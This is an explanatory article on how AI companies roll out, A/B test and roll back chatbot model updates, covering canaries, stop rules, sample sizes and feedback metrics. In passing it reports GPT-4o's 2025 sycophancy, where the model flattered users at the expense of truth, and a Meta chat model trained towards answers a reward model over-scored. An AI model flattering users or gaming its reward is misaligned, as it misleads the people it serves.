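# Staged rollout, A/B testing and rollback of frontier AI model updates

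## What a model update is and how it reaches users

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chatbot is such a model with an application built around it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their models on servers in data centres. People reach the models through an app, a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Because the models don't run on users' devices, the company can change a model at any time, and the new version answers the next message. An update is any change the company makes to the model or the application around it, from retraining the model to adding one line to its instructions.

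Updates are frequent and spread fast. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after it launched in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's quick-answering "Instant" models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025. That month, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished the next day.

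### The layers an update can change

A model generates its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time rather than looking it up. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. An update can change the answer by altering the input text, the probabilities, the way tokens are drawn or the length of the process.

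The probabilities come from the model's weights, the large set of numbers that training adjusts. New weights shift the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts the developers did not have in mind. OpenAI retrained GPT-4o in the spring of 2025 partly to make its default personality more intuitive. The new version was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. The model processes both as one text, so changing the prompt can affect every conversation without changing the weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared two leaked versions of the GPT-4o prompt from the time of the flattery problem. The older version told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the newer one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the older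 phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap, which shows that a company can use the prompt to cover a fault that began elsewhere in the system.

Prompt changes can also make a model perform worse unintentionally. In April 2026, Anthropic wanted shorter answers from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, so it added a line to the prompt that capped the text between steps at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and it reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that two models scored 3% lower on one of them with the line in place. A likely reason is that a model's working text becomes input for its next step, so limiting that text also limits the information the model can use.

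Default settings matter because most people never change them. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered this setting in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. In January 2026, while deliberately shortening two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings, OpenAI accidentally shortened a third and took 25 days to restore it.

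The application around a model decides how much of the conversation, which files and which remembered facts about the user reach the model. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

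The lowest layer is the serving code, which assigns requests to machines and carries out the computation. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for equal quality on all of them. The serving code also limits the random choice of each token to the most likely ones, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. In August 2025 a faulty configuration on the Google chips gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this fault and two others to infrastructure alone.

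Users cannot tell from a model's name alone which of these layers they are getting. In August 2026, OpenAI released new models in ChatGPT named GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but kept the July models of the same names in ChatGPT's Work mode and in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month. People who disagree about whether "GPT-5.6" has become worse may be talking about different models.

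### How training produces a candidate

New weights usually come from post-training. Pre-training teaches a base model to predict text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant. OpenAI describes two stages of post-training. First, the model learns from example answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

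A reward signal may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave), or whether users like it. OpenAI has not published its formula. In the simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the score from one signal and each w is the importance the company gives to it. (These w's are separate from the model's own weights.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 0.8 of the total and approval for 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.80 overall and the flattering answer 0.58. If accuracy counts for 0.4 and approval for 0.6, the candid answer scores 0.60 and the flattering answer 0.74. The second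 mixture therefore trains the model towards flattery, even though both signals are reasonable and nobody has asked for flattery.

A single update often combines many small changes to training. OpenAI tests these changes separately, then combines them into one candidate and evaluates it for launch. Separate tests cannot show how the changes interact. Ten changes need only ten separate tests but can be combined in 1,024 ways, so in practice a company first tests the chosen combination when it evaluates the finished candidate. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone.

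### The review path OpenAI described in May 2025

OpenAI publicly described its checks on 2 May 2025, a week after releasing an update that it then had to withdraw. The post describes only OpenAI's process at that time, parts of which the company promised to change.

In offline evaluations, which OpenAI listed first, staff run the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it and score the results for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The scores can show, for example, that a friendlier model has become worse at algebra. OpenAI treated them as a proxy for usefulness, but they cover only what someone thought to write prompts for. In April 2025, none of the tests that OpenAI used for deployment decisions tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

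Expert testing is meant to cover some of that gap. Staff who know the Model Spec well spend hours talking to the candidate model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check" and uses it to look for oddities that scores would miss. A writer for the newsletter Interconnects described how hard it can be to say what is off about a strange model, and how risky it feels to rely on such impressions.

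Safety evaluations were the step where a failure would stop the launch, and OpenAI called them blocking evaluations. They mostly covered harm that a malicious user might try to do with the model's help, but OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It ran tests for invented facts and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. For the most capable models, the company checked for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses.

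If a candidate looked good after all this, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of real users. It compared the candidate with the existing version on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Real users send requests that test writers would not think of, so this step can expose a model that does well on prepared prompts but annoys people in practice. The test can detect harm only if the harm affects what users click or how often they return.

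People then decided whether to release the update. For GPT-4o, a few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores were good and the A/B test was favourable. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release.

Anthropic described similar steps in September 2025: benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and a first deployment to small groups. OpenAI has changed its process since its 2025 account. For the August 2026 update, it used test sets built from difficult real conversations, along with simulated long exchanges on subjects such as self-harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm simulation, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm in its live experiment. It released the model and said it would look into the mismatch.

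### Widening, limiting and reversing a release

In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a growing share of users or traffic and checks the results before each increase. Engineers call the first small share of traffic a canary. In November 2026, OpenAI began merging ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes for a small group of Pro subscribers and asked them for feedback ahead of a wider change in December, as reported in TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone*. Some staged rollouts leave little time for checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 announced GPT-6 for paying users that day and for free users from the next, so OpenAI had scheduled the second stage before the first had produced any results.

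An A/B test is a live experiment in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their outcomes, as OpenAI did with a small number of ChatGPT users before it released the GPT-4o update. A canary release can reveal a crash without a comparison group, but random assignment lets the company attribute a difference in outcomes to the update rather than to the kind of users who received it.

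A rollback returns users to an earlier version of a model. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. OpenAI had intended that version to improve the length of answers.

A feature pause switches off one capability while the rest of the product keeps running. OpenAI did this on a small scale in the same month, disabling temporary chats for its o3-pro model until it could resolve a technical issue.

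Restricted access means a company releases a model only to chosen users, or holds back some of its capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way on 26 June 2026, offering it first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the company's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Paying ChatGPT users started to receive the Sol model on 9 July.

### Why reversing a chatbot differs from reversing ordinary software

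A company can roll back a chatbot update much as it would any other software update, by sending traffic back to the older weights, prompt or code. The difficulty is establishing that something is wrong and that the older version is better. When a payroll program miscalculates tax, by contrast, somebody can point to the rule it breaks, and engineers can restore the previous version, rerun the calculation and see the right figure.

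One reason is that no full specification of correct output exists. The Model Spec comes closest for OpenAI, but it sets out principles in prose, and OpenAI calls it a living document and revised it four times between September 2025 and August 2026. Even clear aims can conflict. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported from OpenAI's own documents that the new version made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI adjusts that score for length, so the shorter answers alone do not explain the drop. Payroll software that became less accurate after an update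 would be rolled back the same day. Whether a chatbot update like this one is an improvement depends on how much a person values brevity and candour against accuracy, and OpenAI released it and published the results alongside it.

Answers also vary from run to run because they are sampled at random. A bad answer may come from a fault or from chance, and an engineer who repeats the prompt may get a good one. During its 2025 faults, Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. In both August 2025 and March 2026, the company at first had trouble telling early complaints from normal variation in user feedback. To show that a fault exists, engineers need to collect many answers from each version and compare how often each version fails.

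An update can also change a chatbot's personality, which people notice and some mind a great deal. One of the first users of the merged ChatGPT complained on Reddit that the personality they had worked to shape had vanished. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users called the move to GPT-6.2 painful (Blake, 2026). Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o failure to a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in the personality. Unlike fixing an outage, though, rolling back a personality can take away something users had come to like. In OpenAI's A/B test, users had seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew.

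## How exposure is widened in stages

Testing before release cannot find every fault, so companies limit how many people receive an update at first, then increase the number in steps. Engineers call this series of increases a ramp. They hold the update at each step for a set time, called the soak period, so that slower faults have time to appear.

The method comes from ordinary software. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in a handbook on running online services, traces most of the company's incidents to new code or new configuration. The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. But researchers have done little formal work on canary releases for AI models whose input data shift over time, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026).

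### From staff to everyone

Microsoft has published a detailed account of its ramps. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, described how the company releases changes to Office through a series of groups, from its own developers to the public. At every stage, Microsoft randomly assigns users to the old or the new version. Without that comparison, engineers can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, because usage also moves with weekdays, holidays and other releases. Throughout the ramp they check guardrail metrics, which are measures such as the crash rate that must not get worse by more than a set margin, whatever else improves. For the canary, which Microsoft does not treat as a separate stage, the music service Spotify gives figures in *What is a Canary Release?*

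| Stage | Who gets the update | What staff watch | Soak period | What stops the increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | From under a hundred to a few thousand employees, in two groups | Whether the change works; crashes | Up to a week for each group | A serious bug, or a guardrail metric about 10% worse | Xia and colleagues |
| Opt-in testers | Tens to hundreds of thousands of volunteers | Guardrail metrics; use of the new feature; engagement | 2–4 weeks | Harm to any metric, or no gain in use of the feature | Xia and colleagues |
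| Canary | About 1% of users | Crashes, errors, delays | From a few hours | Obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes | Spotify |
| Rising percentages | Hundreds of thousands to millions of ordinary users | Engagement and satisfaction; guardrail metrics | 2–4 weeks or longer | No improvement, or losses that outweigh the gains | Xia and colleagues |

Before any of these stages, a company can test a candidate on real conversations without showing users its answers. OpenAI takes recent conversations with a deployed model, removes the model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. Staff then look for new kinds of fault and estimate how often each would occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, these forecasts got the direction of change right 92% of the time for behaviours whose real rate changed by a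 factor of at least 1.5. Because users in those conversations were talking to the old model, a replay cannot show how they would have reacted to the new one.

Engineers can also copy live requests to the new version and discard its answers, a practice they call shadow traffic. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places this step between the offline tests and the canary, for new hardware and serving code as well as new weights.

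Staff get updates first because a fault does the least damage among people who expect faults and can describe them. Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of Office rollouts from 2018. At the staff stages, 35% of them changed a guardrail metric by more than chance would explain. The change appeared within three days in 79% of those cases and within seven in the rest. The researchers recommended one week at these stages because a second would have added only about 20% more users and, they predicted, revealed a new change in just 3% of rollouts.

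Employees are a poor sample of the public. Their work is similar to one another's, and some run versions the public never gets. After the Claude Code faults of March and April 2026, Anthropic promised to put a larger share of its staff on the exact public build.

Volunteers are more varied than staff but keener than the average user. In 2017 Microsoft tried a new default layout for Word on Android devices. Most volunteers who sent comments liked it because it made editing easier. But measured engagement rose only among the 30% or so who had created or edited a document, and fell among those who only read. Microsoft redesigned the feature and released a more limited version. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases, and its volunteers are likely to differ from ordinary users in the same way.

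People in the canary have not asked for the update, unlike volunteers. Engineers call the people who stay on the old version the control. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends introducing changes to a language model's prompt to 5–10% of traffic first, for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back at once if user satisfaction falls. This advice is for people who build applications and does not describe any laboratory's practice. Google advises sending more traffic through a canary when requests vary more, which would apply to a chatbot that gets everything from recipes to legal questions.

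As the group grows, smaller effects become detectable. Detecting a change half the size takes about four times as many people. Microsoft could typically detect changes of about 10% among staff, 1–3% among volunteers and 0.5% among the general public. Later stages therefore catch effects that earlier ones miss. About 30% of Office rollouts at the volunteer and public stages still moved a guardrail metric.

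xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, ran a ramp on live traffic from 1 to 14 November 2025. As xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes, the company sent a growing share of requests to preliminary builds of its new model without announcing it, and ran blind comparisons between old and new answers. The new model won 64.78% of them. But *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems that modify themselves, argues that a candidate should not change during a canary, because staff would then be monitoring something that had never passed the earlier tests. xAI used more than one build and published a single figure, so it is unclear which build the figure describes.

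Releasing an update to everyone ends the comparison between versions, because nobody remains on the old one. Staff can keep monitoring, but they have to compare this week with last week, and many other things change between weeks. A company can preserve the comparison by leaving a small group on the old version, but it then has to run both versions.

The large laboratories have published much less than Microsoft about their stages. OpenAI gave dates for the one-day GPT-4o rollout but not the size of the A/B test before it, and xAI gave the length of its ramp. Anthropic did not give the size of its canary groups, and when it promised in April 2026 to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable, it gave no lengths or sizes. None of these accounts includes a percentage for any stage or the threshold at which staff would have stopped the rollout.

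Businesses that build on these models can roll out updates in stages too, but only if they know when the model has changed. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, point out that providers update hosted models without explicit version changes. They propose that each business write rules for how the model may behave in its product and block any update that fails tests of those rules. A business can block an update only while the provider keeps the older version available.

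### Keeping each person on one version

Software can randomly choose which requests or which users get an update. For a chatbot, it should choose by user. A common method hashes a person's account number and the update's name into a number from 0 to 99, which is always the same for that person and update. At 1% exposure, only people with the number 0 get the update. At 10%, people with the numbers 0 to 9 get it, so everyone who already had the update keeps it.

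If the software assigned each request to a version at random, a single conversation could switch between versions. Google describes how this can distort the comparison, because the canary's response to one request may change the user's next request, which may then go to the control. The problem is worse in a chatbot, where a reply from the new version would become part of the input for later replies from the old one. Staff also couldn't tell whether the update made people return less often, since everyone would have used both versions.

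Keeping each person on one version concentrates the harm on fewer people. Anthropic saw a similar effect in August 2025, when some requests to its Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers. Its routing was "sticky", so a person's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. As a result, some users repeatedly got worse answers, while others noticed nothing wrong.

### Stop rules

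A stop rule specifies in advance the measure and value that will halt the ramp, and who has the authority to halt it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* requires an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to stop. Without them, staff who have spent months on an update can easily explain away a bad result.

Software can apply simple rules automatically. Microsoft's system alerts the responsible staff when a metric crosses a preset threshold, and teams can set it to shut down a rollout if key metrics get dramatically worse. Spinnaker, a release tool that Netflix and Google built, lets engineers mark a metric such as the error rate as critical. According to Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a bad value then fails the whole canary, whatever the other scores are. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, *Towards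 trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers such as alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool use.

A stop rule depends on a sound comparison between the new version and the old one. In an example from Google, a canary gets 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests. The error rate across the whole service is only 1%, which can look like ordinary noise, so engineers need to calculate the rate for each version separately. Spinnaker recommends comparing the canary with a fresh copy of the old version that starts at the same time and gets the same amount of traffic. The measurements should also cover only the time since the canary began, because an errors-per-hour figure for a 30-minute canary would include errors from before it started.

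Adding rules also makes false alarms more likely. If staff watch 12 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Xia and colleagues used a stricter 1% threshold when they evaluated Microsoft's rollouts, which would reduce that chance to 11%. Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics and choosing those that best indicate problems users would notice.

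### The arithmetic of exposure

The harm an update does before a company stops it is roughly:

expected harm = users exposed × harm rate × time to detection

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users a day, an update harms 1 in 10,000 of the users exposed to it each day, and staff need two days to notice and stop it. At 100% exposure, the expected number of harms is 100,000,000 × 0.0001 × 2 = 20,000. At 1% exposure, it is 200.

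Detection usually takes longer in a smaller group because fewer reports arrive. In this example, though, the canary would do less harm than a full release unless detection took 100 times as long (200 days). The harm increases if staff miss the fault at an early stage. If it goes unnoticed through two days at 1% and staff stop the rollout after two days at 10%, the total is 200 + 2,000 = 2,200 harms.

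A slow rollout can also cause harm. If an update repairs a fault of this size, each day at 1% exposure leaves 99 million people on the faulty version, and the fault harms 9,900 of them. A company therefore has good reason to release an urgent repair faster than a change to the model's personality.

The formula assumes that staff will detect the fault, but a rare fault may not occur in a small canary. If a fault affects each user independently with probability p, the chance that none of n users encounters it is (1 − p)^n. For a canary of 10,000 users and a fault that affects 3 in 10,000, that is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%, so the canary has about a 95% chance of showing at least one case. In general, a canary needs about 3/p users for a 95% chance of at least one case, which statisticians call the rule of three.

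If a canary of 10,000 users shows no cases of a fault, staff can be about 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than 3 users in 10,000. A fault that affects 1 user in 100,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing in that canary, but it would affect 5,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. A canary would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

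One case is enough only if staff can recognise it as a fault. Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer are easy to spot, but a thumbs-down rating could have many causes. If 1% of users give one on an ordinary day, a canary of 10,000 users will produce about 100 even if the update has no fault. Staff then have to compare the number with the control group's, and a single extra rating is not enough to show a fault.

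### Separate ramps for each kind of hardware and cloud

A fault may affect only one of the types of chip or cloud providers that a model runs on. If 10% of the users in a 10,000-person canary reach a particular type of chip, only 1,000 people are testing the update there. By the rule of three, the canary then has a 95% chance of revealing a fault on that chip only if the fault affects at least 3 in 1,000 of its users. Engineers can avoid this problem by running a separate ramp on each platform, with its own control group and stop rule.

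The same fault can affect very different shares of requests on different platforms. When Anthropic misrouted Sonnet 4 requests in August and September 2025, the fault affected 16% of them in the worst hour on its own service. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A canary on Google's cloud alone would almost certainly have missed the fault. Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to its own service and Google's cloud by 16 September, and to Amazon's by 18 September.

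### What a ramp cannot show

A ramp cannot reveal a harm that takes longer to develop than the ramp lasts. Microsoft typically runs its volunteer stage for two weeks partly because some measures, such as whether people return after seven days, need that long to become valid. Growing reliance on a chatbot for personal advice could take months to become a problem. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

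Staff also cannot stop a ramp over a fault they don't measure. A chatbot that encourages someone to make a bad decision can still answer on time and without returning an error, and adding more users would only make those same measurements more precise.

Other faults appear only at full load. According to Google, performance faults typically need heavy traffic, so an update may pass an overnight canary and then fail the next afternoon. With a language model, load can affect the content of the answers as well as their speed, because servers process requests in batches whose size can vary with traffic. One fault that Anthropic found in 2025 sometimes produced completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. Shadow traffic can expose such faults earlier because engineers can test the new version at realistic batch sizes before anyone relies on its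 answers. However, copying all the traffic takes about as much hardware as serving the real users, and if the two versions share a cache (a store of recent results), the new one may appear faster than it is.

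## How an A/B test compares two versions of a model

An A/B test compares users who get the new version of a model (the treatment group) with users who stay on the old version (the control group). Each group is an arm of the test.

Web companies used A/B testing heavily before chatbots existed. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, draws on their work at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, which each ran more than 20,000 such experiments a year. OpenAI ran tests with software from Statsig, which lets companies compare versions and switch features on and off. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) that it was buying the firm, subject to regulatory approval. OpenAI gave no price, but SiliconANGLE reported $1.1 billion in *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025).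 Under the deal, Statsig's founder was to run product engineering for ChatGPT and Codex.

### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

Comparisons without random assignment can mislead badly. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users see more errors and crashes and rarely cancel. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it offered a new model in a menu and compared the people who chose it with those who didn't. Early adopters probably use the product more and would return more often whichever model they had.

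With random assignment, the version a user gets doesn't depend on what kind of user they are. Heavy users, newcomers and people in distress end up in both arms in roughly equal proportions, as do people with traits that nobody has recorded. Both arms also go through the same weekdays, news events and outages. Any difference in their outcomes is therefore due to either the update or chance.

Staff account for chance by calculating a confidence interval for the difference between the two versions. If they repeated the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. When the 95% interval excludes zero, they call the result statistically significant at the 5% level.

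Staff can attribute a difference to the update only if they count everyone they assigned to either version. If an update drives some people away, comparing only those still active in the last week leaves out the people it put off most. To check the testing system, Kohavi and Longbotham recommend regular A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. About 5% of these should produce a significant difference by chance. If many more do, something is wrong with the assignment or the calculation.

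Live tests are worth running because other evidence often fails to predict what users will prefer. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested on its experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source program that writes and edits code. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of seven kinds of task.

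A cheaper substitute for a live test is to have language models play the users. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, checked such a simulation against 16 live experiments on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The simulation agreed with the live experiments on the direction of change in 86% of the comparisons where both found a significant change. Because that figure excludes all other comparisons, it doesn't measure how often the simulation misses an effect. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) adds that nobody can verify in advance that simulated users will react as people do to something truly new, which is when a company would most like to rely on them. Zhu and colleagues used their simulation as a screen before running a live test.

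### What staff measure

A test needs a main metric, chosen before it starts, for judging whether the new version is better. Kohavi and Longbotham say it should be measurable within about two weeks and should predict progress toward the company's long-term goals. The number of searches is a bad metric for a search engine, because worse results make people search more. The number of messages has the same flaw for a chatbot, since people may send more messages because they are interested or because the earlier answers didn't help.

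Guardrail metrics limit how much harm a change may do elsewhere while improving the main metric. When Microsoft's search engine Bing tested adverts with extra links, the main metric was revenue per user. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell. By showing fewer adverts to offset the space the links took up, Bing could still gain tens of millions of dollars a year with no net effect on users.

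OpenAI has listed thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use as metrics for A/B tests of chat models. Users rarely give ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for programmers, for nine weeks and found ratings on about 0.6% of turns. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with people 10 to 30 times as likely to respond in some kinds of conversation as in others. In October 2024, 75.7% of ratings from Claude users were thumbs up. But raters are self-selected, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) cautions, so the figure doesn't measure how satisfied users are in general.

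An update can change which users bother to rate, so the raters in the two arms may differ even though random assignment makes the users alike. Suppose each arm has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 are contented and 2,000 are unhappy. On the old version, 1% of the contented users click thumbs up and 4% of the unhappy ones click thumbs down, which gives 80 of each and a positive share of 50%. If the new version's warmer tone prompts 2% of the contented users to click, the positive share rises to 67% although nobody is happier. The thumbs-down rate per assigned user stays at 0.8%. Staff can avoid this error by tracking thumbs up and thumbs down separately and dividing each by the number of users in the arm.

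Chen and colleagues had ratings for only about 5% of interactions, so they trained a model to predict the missing ones from features such as the user's tone and whether the program had submitted finished code. Their estimate of the average rating in each arm is:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Here λ is a weight that grows as the predictions become more reliable. Subtracting the predictions for rated sessions cancels any consistent error in the predicting model. The method narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40%, a reduction that would otherwise take nearly three times as many ratings. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. In this study they were similar on most features, but the rated sessions had noticeably more user messages.

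Measures of use cover all users, including those who never rate responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes Meta's tests of models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to each arm and measured engagement breadth and depth over a week. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user was active. If the periods are days, someone who chatted on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is the total amount of activity divided by the number of users who were active at least once. Meta reported each as a lift, the percentage by which the treatment average exceeds the control average. Seven of the eight models it tested after the public launch raised both measures.

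Depth can rise when an update drives people away, because it counts only the people who still use the product. Suppose 50 heavy users send 20 messages each and 50 light users send 2 each, so that depth is 11. If an update drives away half the light users and changes nothing else, depth rises to 14. Breadth falls, so staff need to read the two together.

Return rates measure whether people come back within a set number of days. In a live test, Zhu and colleagues found that a new version of Ash raised return rates over several periods. They would have preferred to measure symptoms of depression with a standard questionnaire, but many users abandon such surveys, whereas software logs a return automatically. They note that Ash users who engage more also tend to improve more. This association has the same weakness as the one between crashes and loyalty in Office 365, since people who feel better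 may be more likely to keep using Ash.

### Side-by-side choices and the win rate

In a side-by-side comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The comparison is fair only if the person doesn't know which version wrote which answer and the answers appear in random order. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new version wins, and 50% means that people have no overall preference between the versions.

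The win rate depends on how staff count ties. If the new version wins 500 comparisons, loses 300 and ties 200, its win rate is 62.5% when staff drop the ties and 60% when they count each tie as half a win. It is hard to interpret a published win rate without knowing which method was used.

With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval extends about 3 points either side of the result, so a win rate of 56% is clearly above 50%, but 52% could be due to chance. Telling a true win rate of 52% from 50% with 80% reliability takes about 4,900 comparisons. In Meta's tests before public launch, human judges preferred each new version to the last in only 50.2% to 52.5% of cases, so the individual gains were small. The judges held whole conversations and compared two answers at every turn. Meta's software then picked one of the two at random to continue the conversation, so that the history would not favour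 either model.

A win rate measures how often people prefer a model's answers, but not how much the difference matters. A model could win 60 comparisons because its openings were friendlier and lose 40 because it got facts wrong. People also judge one answer at a time, so their choices can't show whether they would come back the following week.

Some win rates are automated. Meta trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer and used it to score new versions. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on prompts from user conversations, but in the live test its breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chat model towards answers that the reward model scored too highly. Meta now aims to keep automated win rates below 65% and treats a higher one as a warning.

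### How many users a test needs

A test with too few users can easily miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Companies commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means a one-in-five chance of missing the effect and a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is none. For an outcome that each user either has or lacks, the number of users needed is approximately:

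n per arm = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the rate in the control group and d is the smallest difference that staff want to detect. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the factor of 2 accounts for chance variation in both arms.

Suppose 1% of users give a thumbs-down in the control group, and staff want to detect a rise of a twentieth, to 1.05%. Then p = 0.01 and d = 0.0005:

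n = 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² ≈ 634,000 users per arm

Serious harms are often much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To detect an update that raises this rate by a fifth, to 0.084%, staff would use p = 0.0007 and d = 0.00014:

n = 16 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 / 0.00014² ≈ 571,000 users per arm

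This calculation leaves out the errors staff make in identifying the state, and when a state is rare, even a small error rate matters. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the people who show these signs but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It then flags about 0.56% of the control group, and nearly nine in ten of those flags are wrong. The same rise of a fifth now appears as a difference of only 0.000125, with much more noise, and the test needs about 5.7 million users per arm, ten times as many as with error-free identification.

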